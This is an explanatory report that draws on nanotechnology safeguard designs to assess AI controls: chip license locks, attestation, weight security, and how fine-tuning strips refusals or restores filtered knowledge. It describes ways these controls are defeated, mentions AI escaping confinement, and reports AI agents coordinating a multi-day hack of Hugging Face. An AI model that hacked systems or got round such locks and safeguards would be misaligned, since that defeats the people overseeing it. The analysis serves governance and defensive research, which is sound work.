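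In most early designs, a self-copying machine carried its own plans, though it does not have to. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a universal computer directing a universal constructor, which could build anything it was directed to build. In their survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that von Neumann's machines held a complete set of plans in memory. So did Drexler's first assembler, and so do all living things. A machine that carries its own plans needs nothing more from its maker if it escapes.

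*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that has the machinery to build another device like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to interpret them. A machine that lacks any of these is not an autonomous replicator, even if it can make copies with outside help.

### Constructors without plans

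In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed broadcasting instructions to the machines, for example as changes in pressure, instead of storing the instructions inside them. Researchers call this the broadcast architecture. Freitas and Merkle recount that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle developed the same idea in stages that year. His first design still had a computer and some memory in each assembler. If a central source repeated its instructions periodically, an assembler would need to store only enough of them to keep working until the next broadcast. By the end of 1992, Merkle had moved all the computing into one large, ordinary computer. He called the remaining tiny machines "gutless wonders" because they could barely carry out an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left".

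These machines, called constructors, could still multiply. Freitas and Merkle describe a process that works roughly as follows.

1. A central computer holds the plans, works out the next movement and broadcasts it.
2. A constructor makes that movement, and over many such steps it assembles a second constructor.
3. Both constructors then follow the broadcast and build two more. If every constructor builds one copy per round, 20 rounds produce about a million.
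4. The operator changes the broadcast, and the whole population starts making a product instead.

If the broadcast ends, the constructors stop wherever they are, because they contain no instructions for the next movement. A constructor with some memory would keep going until it used up its stored instructions, much as a licensed chip runs until its allowance is gone. Until then, the constructor could do only what those instructions specified, whereas a chip with a day's license can run any computation its owner chooses that day.

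Living cells contain a natural version of this arrangement. The nucleus holds the DNA and sends out instructions as messenger RNA. Up to ten million ribosomes, simpler structures outside the nucleus, follow these instructions to build proteins. Blocking the messenger RNA stops production. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which a blocking molecule reduced production of one protein by 98 percent.

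A ribosome gets its instructions from the nucleus, but the cell as a whole carries its own plans and needs none from outside. Whether a system counts as dependent therefore varies with where one draws its boundary.

Engineers had reasons besides safety to like constructors without plans. Each constructor is smaller and simpler than a full assembler, and an operator can quickly switch all of them to a new product. Brown (2000) added in a mailing-list discussion that simpler machines would make the first assemblers easier to build. An engineer might therefore choose the broadcast architecture without caring about safety. A license requirement offers an AI chip's owner no such benefit, unless the government would forbid the chip's sale without it. The requirement adds circuits and administrative work that the chip doesn't need in order to function.

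Another participant in that discussion worried that machines that obey broadcasts could receive bad instructions. Brown answered that a system with only a few complex controllers can include more backup parts in each one. This makes a breakdown less likely, but someone who took over the broadcast could still direct every constructor at once. A plain chip license is safer in this respect, because a thief with the signing keys could keep chips running but could not use a license to choose what they compute.

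### Supplied parts and the Foresight Guidelines

A designer can withhold a material instead of information. In what Freitas and Merkle call the vitamin architecture, a replicator needs a part it cannot make, just as people need vitamins from food. Their example is gut bacteria from which researchers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria can live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it.

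The missing gene does not limit the bacteria inside the gut. Dependence on a material limits a machine only where it cannot get that material, so designers of artificial cells often choose chemicals that do not exist in the environment.

One advantage of supplied parts over broadcast instructions is that they are harder to copy. Someone who recorded a complete broadcast might be able to replay it, unless encryption prevented this. A vitamin part is built into one machine, so the next machine needs another.

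Researchers later put both ideas into a set of voluntary rules. In February 1999, Drexler, Merkle and others met at a workshop in Monterey, California, organized by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded, and a sister organization. The resulting Foresight Guidelines recommended several built-in safeguards:

- The device needs one artificial fuel, or "vitamins" that are absent from nature.
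- It cannot replicate, or in some cases even operate, without a broadcast.
- Its control signals run through the whole device, which prevents its parts from working separately.
- It has a programmed termination date.

Fuel, vitamins and broadcasts all provide something the device lacks, whereas a termination date only makes a complete device stop on schedule. The Guidelines also recommended encrypting a replicator's plans so that any copying error would scramble them. This would prevent gradual evolution, because an error would make the copy useless instead of slightly different.

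### Accidents and deliberate abuse

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from surviving mutations or evolving, and if it does not compete with living things for resources. They recommend broadcast control and vitamin parts as the main way to achieve this. They write that broadcast control alone "virtually eliminates" the likelihood that a system could replicate outside a highly artificial setting.

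Their definition is mostly about what a machine might do by itself. It protects well against accidents, since a constructor with no memory is very unlikely to acquire a complete set of plans by chance. It offers less protection against an engineer who adds the plans on purpose. To deal with such people, Freitas and Merkle proposed a legal ban on replicators that are not inherently safe, enforced nationally and internationally.

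By 2004 Drexler had concluded that manufacturers did not need self-replicating machines, and he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued this in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. According to the abstract in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), highly productive "nanofactories" would not have to move about, use natural resources or undergo small mutations. They would use simple tools fixed in place, and an arm removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb without a socket.

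Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could still build a dangerous replicator, though with great difficulty and little incentive. They wanted governments to prohibit building one, but they considered deliberate abuse of ordinary nanofactories the greater danger. Weapons that don't replicate would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract investment. A factory could therefore depend completely on its operator and still be dangerous if the operator used it to make weapons.

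Others thought the replicator problem would remain. Kurzweil called the broadcast architecture a good idea that would make nanotechnology safer than biology, but he said determined people could defeat it. Jacobstein, who led several revisions of the Guidelines, wrote that a sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer an autonomous replicator. He also warned that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective could leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Both men wanted built-in limits as well as an "immune system" of defenses that would find and disable hostile machines.

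Nobody has tested these arguments on a working molecular assembler. Freitas and Merkle report that Zyvex, which employed them both, won a $25 million US government contract in 2001 to develop prototypes of larger, microscale assemblers. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quoted the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who still counted molecular nanotechnology among the "sci-fi" inventions that advanced AI might produce.

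### How to tell the two apart

Freitas and Merkle's survey also covers machines that carry their own plans but stop on an outside signal. One example is *BattleBots*, a television competition between armed robots. The rules required every robot to cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second if its remote-control transmitter stopped sending.

A robot that a person steers by radio gets all its directions from the signal, as well as its permission to run. If someone removed the shut-off circuit and then switched off the transmitter, the robot might roll on for a while, but it could not fight. The competition also allowed autonomous robots, which contain their own programs for fighting. They need the signal only for permission, so without the shut-off circuit they could keep fighting with no transmitter.

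The same test works for other machines. Suppose someone disables whatever enforces the stop and cuts off the outside supply. If the rest of the machine still does its job, the permission was a removable check. Otherwise, the outside supply was an essential part of the machine.

A check can be inside the machine and still be removable in this sense. Freitas and Merkle describe a tobacco plant to which researchers added a gene that kills its seeds and a second gene that suppresses the first. If the plant crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds cannot grow. But the plant still has all the genes that tobacco needs to reproduce, so it would be fertile if it lost the killing gene.

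The test of whether a part is essential or removable shows what kind of work an attacker faces, but not how hard that work is. A designer might bury a removable check so deeply that removing it costs more than buying another machine. An essential part might be a short password that a friend can pass on.

### Weights as plans, chips as constructors

In these works, Drexler, Freitas and Merkle wrote about molecular machines, not licenses for AI. Applying their ideas to AI is an analogy, and they might not agree with the conclusions drawn from it.

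Kurzweil compared nanotechnology with AI, though he did not discuss licenses. He thought some version of the broadcast architecture, or some technological immune system, could deal with any given level of nanotechnology. He was much less confident about AI at or above the human level, which would have a copy of its own design and could improve it. He said people could do little against such a system if it were more intelligent than they were and set on destroying them. He hoped AI would grow out of human civilization and share its values.

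In today's AI systems, the weights correspond to the plans and the chips to the constructors. An AI accelerator contains no model when it leaves the factory. It multiplies whatever numbers the software sends it, so the same chip can run a chatbot or a weather simulation. Ordinary chips are therefore already a little like Merkle's gutless wonders. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers corresponds to keeping the plans in the central computer.

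The analogy fails for copying, because a constructor needs raw materials, time and a steady supply of instructions to multiply, while a file of weights needs only storage space. Llama 2 70B, for example, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about two minutes.

Chips also resemble vitamin parts, because a model needs them and cannot make them from its own weights. How much this limits a model depends on how easy chips are to get. Jacobstein drew a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which governments can partly control by limiting access to fissionable material, and mature nanotechnology, which could use ordinary carbon. AI chips are somewhere in between, because few companies can make the advanced ones but a great many are already in use. A model that finds an unlocked chip is like the altered bacteria inside the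 gut.

### What the AI designs leave out

A license contains only permission, unlike a broadcast, which contains information that the work requires. For example, Petrie's 2024 firmware license contributes nothing to the chip's computation, because the chip already has every circuit it needs and its owner already has the model. By the test above, this license is a removable check.

Petrie's embedded security blocks are harder to classify. Because they do part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers, the design resembles the guideline about running control signals through the whole device. But the license supplies only permission, and the functions it unlocks aren't secret, since every chip designer knows how to build a circuit that adds. The lock is hard to remove because someone would have to physically replace those circuits in thousands of places on a finished chip.

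For a user, a model that runs on the developer's server comes closest to the broadcast architecture. The user's phone app contains no model, so removing a check from it would achieve nothing. The app depends on the server even more than a constructor depends on its broadcast instructions, because the constructor does the building itself, while the app only displays an answer the server has produced.

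However, an operator who has both the server and the weights needs no outside authorization to run the system. Freitas and Merkle consider the safety of their architecture especially clear when the central computer is "under our direct control". This reassures people who trust whoever runs that computer, but it gives nobody else a way to stop the system.

Splitting a model can make the copy on a user's own machine similarly dependent. SLIP keeps an essential part of the model on the owner's server. CoreGuard's secret ordering is just as essential, but it is stored in the user's device, so the model needs nothing more from outside.

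An essential dependence therefore need not be continuous. The key to El Feghali and colleagues' tiered models is another example, since a user needs to receive it only once.

| Arrangement | What comes from outside | When it is needed | What the holder has without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast constructor | Instructions | Each movement | A machine with no plan |
| Replicator with vitamin parts | A part it cannot make | Each copy | A machine that cannot copy itself |
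| Server-held weights | Answers | Each request | An app with no model |
| SLIP | Results from the withheld part of the model | Each answer | Most of a model |
| CoreGuard | A secret ordering in protected hardware | Once, with the device | A scrambled model |
| Chip with embedded security blocks | A license | Each renewal | A chip whose blocks have stopped |
| Chip with a firmware license | A license | Each renewal | A complete chip that its firmware holds back |

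Among the AI designs in the table, only server-held weights and SLIP withhold something that is essential and needed repeatedly, so both require a working connection for every answer. The chip licenses can arrive days apart because the chip needs so little from outside. That is convenient for honest owners, but it also means the chip already has every part it needs to compute.

### How far one failure spreads

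Phoenix and Drexler could recommend prohibiting dangerous replicators before anyone had built one. AI developers, however, have already released many open-weight models, which can run without anyone's authorization. Building a dependence on outside authorization into a new model does not restrict the models already released, so it matters mainly for abilities that open models do not yet have.

Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, both from the 1999 workshop, later made a related point about AI with Duettmann in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They consider an AI system that exceeds human intelligence in every field. Even if its makers confined the first one in an "impenetrable virtual box", they argue, knowledge of how to build such systems would spread quickly, and others would build their own and release them. Even a perfect dependence on outside authorization in one system would not limit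 a system that someone else built without it.

Freitas and Merkle thought that safe replicators should probably have a single or centralized source of control. Peterson and colleagues would prefer many AI systems that serve different people and limit one another, because a single controller can be corrupt. The two positions concern different technologies, but they conflict over outside permission, which requires someone to send the broadcast or sign the license. The more completely a machine depends on that party, the more power that party has.

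One autonomous replicator would be enough to cause a disaster, since it could build more. Leaked weights are similar, because people can copy one unprotected file any number of times. Keeping weights on a server makes each user depend heavily on the operator, but one theft can end that dependence for everyone who gets a copy and has the chips to run it.

A chip lock is a weaker kind of dependence, but its failure is easier to contain. An owner who removes the lock from one chip gets one unlocked chip, which cannot produce another, so Petrie's embedded off-switch can tolerate the loss of a few chips. This advantage disappears if an owner can unlock every chip of the same design with little extra work, for example by using a leaked signing key or a mistake in shared firmware.

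## Whether chip locks hold against an owner who has the chip

Most security features in a chip protect its owner from other people, but a license lock restrains the owner, who has physical access to the chip, can ruin a few chips while practicing, and may have years to try. O'Gara and colleagues point out that research on chip security has mostly dealt with keeping users' secrets safe. With licensing, the users may be the attackers, and they may be unusually motivated because secretly escaping a limit on AI work could bring large economic or military advantages.

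### The attackers a lock has to stop

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, with two attackers in mind. The first is a secret project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise, trying to unlock many chips without anyone noticing. The second is a government that has the chips and attacks them openly. Petrie treats resisting the second as a more ambitious goal. Such a government might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and it might know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses.

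In both cases the aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. An attacker with $1 billion could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. That is $100 per security block if each chip has 1,000 blocks, or $10 if each has 10,000. The attacker must also pay for the research needed to find a method out of the same $1 billion.

An attacker who unlocked 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could still perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, in about nine and a half months at the speed assumed earlier. But O'Gara and colleagues write that leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. A lock that met Petrie's goal would therefore keep an attacker well short of the largest training runs, though it might not stop a thief from running a stolen model.

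Ansari adds a weaker but more common type of attacker, companies that want to avoid license fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for mistakes in a chip's software, and Ansari thinks existing protections, such as firmware that runs only with a valid signature, can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware, but only on selected chips. Governments with specialized laboratories could take apart and alter almost any single chip, but could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time.

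How strong the lock needs to be depends on what happens after an attack. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some attackers can afford. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. Ansari argues that chip locks don't have to be tamper-proof, but should make removal more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and make a government's attack leave traces. International nuclear inspections similarly try to detect cheating without making it physically impossible.

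That standard suits a government that has signed an agreement, admits inspectors and fears being caught. It gives much less protection against the government in Petrie's second case, which attacks its chips openly. Other countries would learn what had happened, but the government would already have the unlocked chips.

### When a thousand locks are better than one

Petrie argues for so many security blocks because an attacker has to get past nearly all of them without damaging the chip. The strength of this argument depends on how reliably the attacker can defeat one block. Suppose the attacker must defeat every block, and success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the next. If the chance of defeating one block is *p*, the chance of defeating *n* blocks is *p*ⁿ.

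| Chance of getting past one block | Chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks | Chance with 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

If each chip has 1,000 blocks, an attacker who fails at one block in a hundred would probably ruin 10,000 chips without unlocking any. An attacker who fails at one block in ten thousand would unlock most of the chips. Adding blocks helps, but an attacker can cancel a tenfold increase in blocks by becoming ten times less likely to fail at each one.

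Several features of Petrie's design would keep the failure rate of tampering high. The parts of an advanced chip are smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Petrie would also put the transistors that enforce the lock beside the ones that do useful work, so a slip could break the chip. Blocks could check their licenses at random moments, which would make it harder to disturb them all at once. A block that detected a disturbance could cancel its remaining allowance.

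Time is another obstacle. Petrie doesn't estimate how long the alterations would take. If each block took, say, an hour, altering 1,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips would take 10 million hours, or a year of nonstop work for about 1,140 machines.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that some attacks on hardware are getting easier. The microscopes and editing tools are becoming cheaper, and chipmakers' own methods for finding faults can also help an attacker. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Rebuilding a card is far easier than altering circuits inside a chip, but the reports suggest that people will do physical work on AI hardware at factory scale if it pays well enough.

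Ansari objects that Petrie's blocks may be too small. Each block has a budget of about 40,000 transistors, which Ansari calls "tight" once designers add defenses against attackers who induce errors in the chip, or who measure its power use or radio emissions to learn its secrets. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have found that such defenses take space, power and design effort.

Only blocks that share a secret key with the authorizer need to hide secrets, since those that use public-key signatures contain none. Every kind of block needs protection against induced errors. Space is unlikely to be the main difficulty, because 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors even if the defenses tripled the size of each block. The extra power and design work are harder to judge, because Petrie's paper doesn't include a finished circuit.

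FlexHEG, which seals the AI chip and a supervising processor in one enclosure, doesn't depend on large numbers, and its designers can concentrate their defenses on the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues describe several practical problems with such enclosures. The tamper sensors may stop working if the device loses power, for example during shipping, so it may need a battery. The enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat, and it keeps honest owners from making repairs.

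False alarms would be expensive if the enclosure responded by permanently disabling the chip. If each device had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, a data center with 100,000 devices would lose about ten a year, and each loss could interrupt a training run. If the chance were 1 in 100, the data center would lose about 1,000 devices a year.

### One flaw in every lock

The table above assumes that the blocks fail independently. They might instead share a flaw that defeats all of them together. If the chance of such a flaw is *c*, the chance that an attacker succeeds is

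*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

Let *c* be 1 percent and *p* be 99 percent. With 1,000 blocks, the attacker's chance is just over 1 percent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. With 10,000 blocks it is still 1 percent, because adding blocks does not reduce the risk from a flaw they all share.

Such a flaw could come from the design. An error in the logic that checks licenses would appear in every block. Engineers could also leave a route through the chip that avoids the blocks, and an owner might rewrite software to use only that route. Petrie wants auditors to check that every route passes through several blocks.

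Chips could also be altered during design, manufacture or packaging. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from governments, because a change made at these stages can spread through a whole production run. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart sample chips to look for changes, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the complexity that helps hide the locks from attackers also makes attackers' alterations harder to find.

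Petrie proposes mixing different kinds of blocks in one chip. Engineers could produce several physical layouts from the same logical design, so an attacker would have to work out a separate physical method for each. A mistake in the logic would still appear in every layout, but blocks with different logic and cryptography would help guard against that.

Suppose a chip needs two kinds of block to work properly, and each kind has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both kinds have one is 1 in 10,000. But the two kinds would probably share engineers, design software and a factory, so the real chance would be higher. They might also share parts of the chip. For example, Petrie's license-counting blocks would probably get the power for writing to permanent memory from a common source, which Petrie acknowledges may be vulnerable.

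O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the locks between chips, so that a method that defeats one design works on only a fraction of the chips in use. They expect regular replacement to help too. If an AI accelerator lasts about three years and a new generation arrives every two, chipmakers can repair known flaws in the next generation and make attackers start again. Both measures limit how many chips a flaw affects, but chips an owner has already unlocked stay unlocked until they wear out.

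### Attestation when the owner has the machine

Remote attestation, which gives a distant party signed evidence about what a machine is running, is already used commercially and has had far more scrutiny than chip licenses. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks.

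NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that makers of such systems generally do. The exclusion makes sense for the products' usual customers. A company that rents a server in a guarded data center worries mainly about other customers and the cloud provider's software. It can reasonably assume that nobody will take the server to a laboratory.

A regulator cannot assume that an owner who wants to escape a license will not tamper with the chip. Under Petrie's 2024 firmware scheme, for example, an owner who could forge attestation evidence could stockpile licenses without being detected. A developer who sends encrypted weights to a customer's premises takes a similar risk, because a customer who could forge the evidence could get the key service to release the decryption key.

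Each embedded security block checks the authorizer's signature itself and doesn't rely on attestation to enforce a license, so the 2025 results don't show that these blocks would fail. The results are better evidence against assuming that a security feature built for cloud customers will restrain the machine's owner. According to Ansari, the RAND researchers who proposed offline licensing likewise said that the H100's existing features make some attacks harder but do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

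### Keys that nobody can replace

An owner who can forge licenses doesn't need to tamper with the chip. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods used online. These flaws belong to the mathematics of the methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms chosen to resist attacks by quantum computers.

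Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, a common type that is not among those newer standards. The announcement doesn't reveal whether the findings affect elliptic-curve signatures. A practical way to forge them would have an effect like the theft of a signing key, but the attacker wouldn't have to break in anywhere. The attacker would use the public key, which is in every chip, to work out the private key or to produce valid signatures without it.

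Breaking the signature algorithm would also defeat two precautions against key theft. Giving each batch of chips its own key wouldn't help, because the attacker could break every key. Requiring signatures from five governments wouldn't help either if all five used the same algorithm.

The authorizer could do little about chips already sold, because their public keys are fixed in the wiring. Software is easier to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Petrie has estimated that a chip lock would take two to four years to develop, and he assumes five years of use in his license calculations. If work began in January 2027, the first chips would go out of use between 2034 and 2036, so the algorithm chosen at the start would have to remain secure for seven to nine years.

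The US National Security Agency gave similar advice about hardware in general on December 2. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency told operators of sensitive government systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components that a device's other security checks depend on. These may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so some organizations will have to replace equipment. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning that this could apply even to equipment bought today.

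FlexHEG devices would install new firmware regularly, so they could switch algorithms more easily than Petrie's blocks could. But a device has to check that new firmware is genuine, using a key and an algorithm it already has. If those have failed, an attacker could supply false firmware, so an update is safe only if at least one method of checking still works.

A designer starting now can use the post-quantum standards. This would be a clear improvement, though newer algorithms have been tested against attack for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher Petrie suggests for the blocks with shared secret keys. Neither result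 affected any system in use.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that the readiness of ordinary computer systems should be measured by their ability to change algorithms rather than by faith in any one algorithm. A lock fixed in silicon cannot change, so it has to contain several algorithms from the start. Petrie proposed this in 2025, before the December announcement, partly because a government might know of a weakness that the public did not. If a chip had four equally common kinds of block with unrelated cryptography, a break in one kind would leave three-quarters of the blocks working. However, an honest owner would need valid licenses for all four kinds, so a failure in any one licensing system could stop the chip.

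### How ready the locks are

O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware licensing for AI as "nascent" in 2025. Many of the necessary parts already exist, including secure memory, usage counters and protected areas of processors. But their makers designed them to counter other threats, and a licensing scheme would make them much more attractive targets. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want each part rigorously tested before anyone relies on it for licensing.

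Nobody has extensively tested existing physical defenses on AI accelerators, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and doing so may be difficult without the chipmakers' help. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, while an AI accelerator uses hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to resist even governments, but they acknowledge that several technical problems remain unsolved.

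Ansari's review, published in April 2026, criticizes how policy papers treat these questions. Policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write most of these papers, and they often mention "kill switches" or "on-chip metering" without establishing whether anyone can build them, what they would cost, or which attackers they would withstand. They also tend to discuss finished products and mere concepts as though both were equally available. Ansari finds that the controls most useful for an international treaty, including hardware off-switches, are also among the least developed, and warns that a false sense of security could delay better alternatives.

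The criticism fits much of the literature but is less fair to the papers that describe the locks. Petrie's paper includes circuit sizes and a long list of attacks, and several of O'Gara's coauthors are academic specialists in hardware security. Ansari reviewed published work and did not test any chips, so the paper's doubts about the size of the security blocks are an informed judgment. The three papers agree on the main point, since none reports a working off-switch that has survived an attack.

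### A test that could settle it

An early test could use FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire to try out a circuit before manufacturing it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest them as a starting point if chipmakers won't cooperate. Independent teams could use them to look for mistakes in the license check. But an FPGA differs physically from a finished accelerator, so it couldn't show how hard the real locks would be to alter.

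That would require a batch of real accelerators with the locks built in. A convincing public test would give several independent teams the chips, the complete design and enough money to make a serious attempt. The organizers could publish the cost of each success without publishing the method. The most important number would be the cost of unlocking another chip after the first. If finding a method costs *R* dollars and applying it to each chip costs *m* dollars, the lock meets Petrie's goal against the secret project when

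*R* + 10,000*m* > $1 billion.

If the research cost $200 million, for example, unlocking each chip would have to cost more than $80,000 for the lock to hold. A flaw shared across chips could bring the cost per chip close to zero, and then the lock would fail unless the flaw cost a billion dollars to find. A team that spent $50 million and unlocked nothing would have shown only that its methods were inadequate, so confidence in the lock would have to grow over repeated attempts, as it does for cryptographic algorithms.

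Public teams cannot reproduce everything a government might know or be able to do. For governments that accept inspections, a more useful test would measure how well inspectors detect tampering. The organizers could secretly alter some chips, both in the factory and afterwards, mix them with untouched ones, and ask inspectors to identify the altered ones. If the inspectors missed most of them, the locks would not meet Ansari's standard of leaving detectable traces, however expensive they were to remove.

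## Whether a stolen, retrained or imitated model escapes the lock

People can gain a model's abilities without authorization even when the locks on all the chips still work. A thief can copy the weights, someone with a restricted copy can retrain it to remove the restriction, and a customer who never sees the weights can train a different model on the original's answers.

### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines weight theft and draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who takes finished weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 for a billion. The architecture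 is harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

Controls on the developer's servers would not affect a stolen copy, and neither would a government order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline. Encryption helps only if the thief gets the encrypted file and not the decrypted weights that a machine uses during inference.

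RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The largest models take up terabytes, which RAND says makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. Copying out a terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the operator limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, it would take more than 11 days. Chatbot answers are mostly text, so the connection could still carry a great many of them.

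RAND defined five security levels, according to the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable institutions, such as leading intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations |

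According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the leading laboratories' actual level on this scale is not public. Anthropic uses its own scale. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4 and later models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy keeps this standard for all its models and now requires protection against insiders. That description is closest to RAND's level 3.

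Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own plans. It names RAND's level 4 in the industry recommendations, which is not a claim that Anthropic has reached that level.

Level 5 is further off. RAND judged in 2024 that robust protection against states was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to set out the requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Weights held on servers are therefore better protected against customers and criminals than against governments. Governments are also the thieves most likely to own thousands of chips.

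The intruder may also be an AI system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Removing a model's refusals

People who have stolen or downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests or to learn something it doesn't know. Stopping refusals is much easier, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still have the answer in its weights.

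In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive nine kinds of tampering in 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. They searched for the most damaging settings for each combination of model and method. They excluded results in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model damaged that badly may stop refusing but be of little use.

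They then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the tampering that worked best against it. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Even fine-tuning on harmless material weakened the refusals, so a customer can remove this kind of safeguard by accident.

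In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks to keep later fine-tuning from removing its safeguards. Other teams soon found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, it lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45 percent for the unprotected version.

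The inventors of other defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. But according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best safeguards added after the main training last a few hundred steps at most when somebody else tests them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) explains that newer safeguards are still weak because they suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge behind them in place.

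A refusal is therefore a removable check, in the sense used for nanotechnology. The model is already able to answer, and a small change to the weights removes the refusal.

### Restoring knowledge the model never had

A developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by removing text about biology with possible weapons uses before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

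The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could.

That is a real improvement, but the attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $170 at the hourly price of $5 per chip given in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can afford a few hundred steps can probably afford several thousand more. They think good training text may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used came from a project that reportedly spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

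Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A search tool could therefore supply some of the information the developer had removed, though only what it can find.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the same models and found that a change that took little compute could erase the filtered version's advantage without changing a model's answers. This shows that missing knowledge doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, but their runs were much shorter than O'Brien's, so they don't show that filtering never helps.

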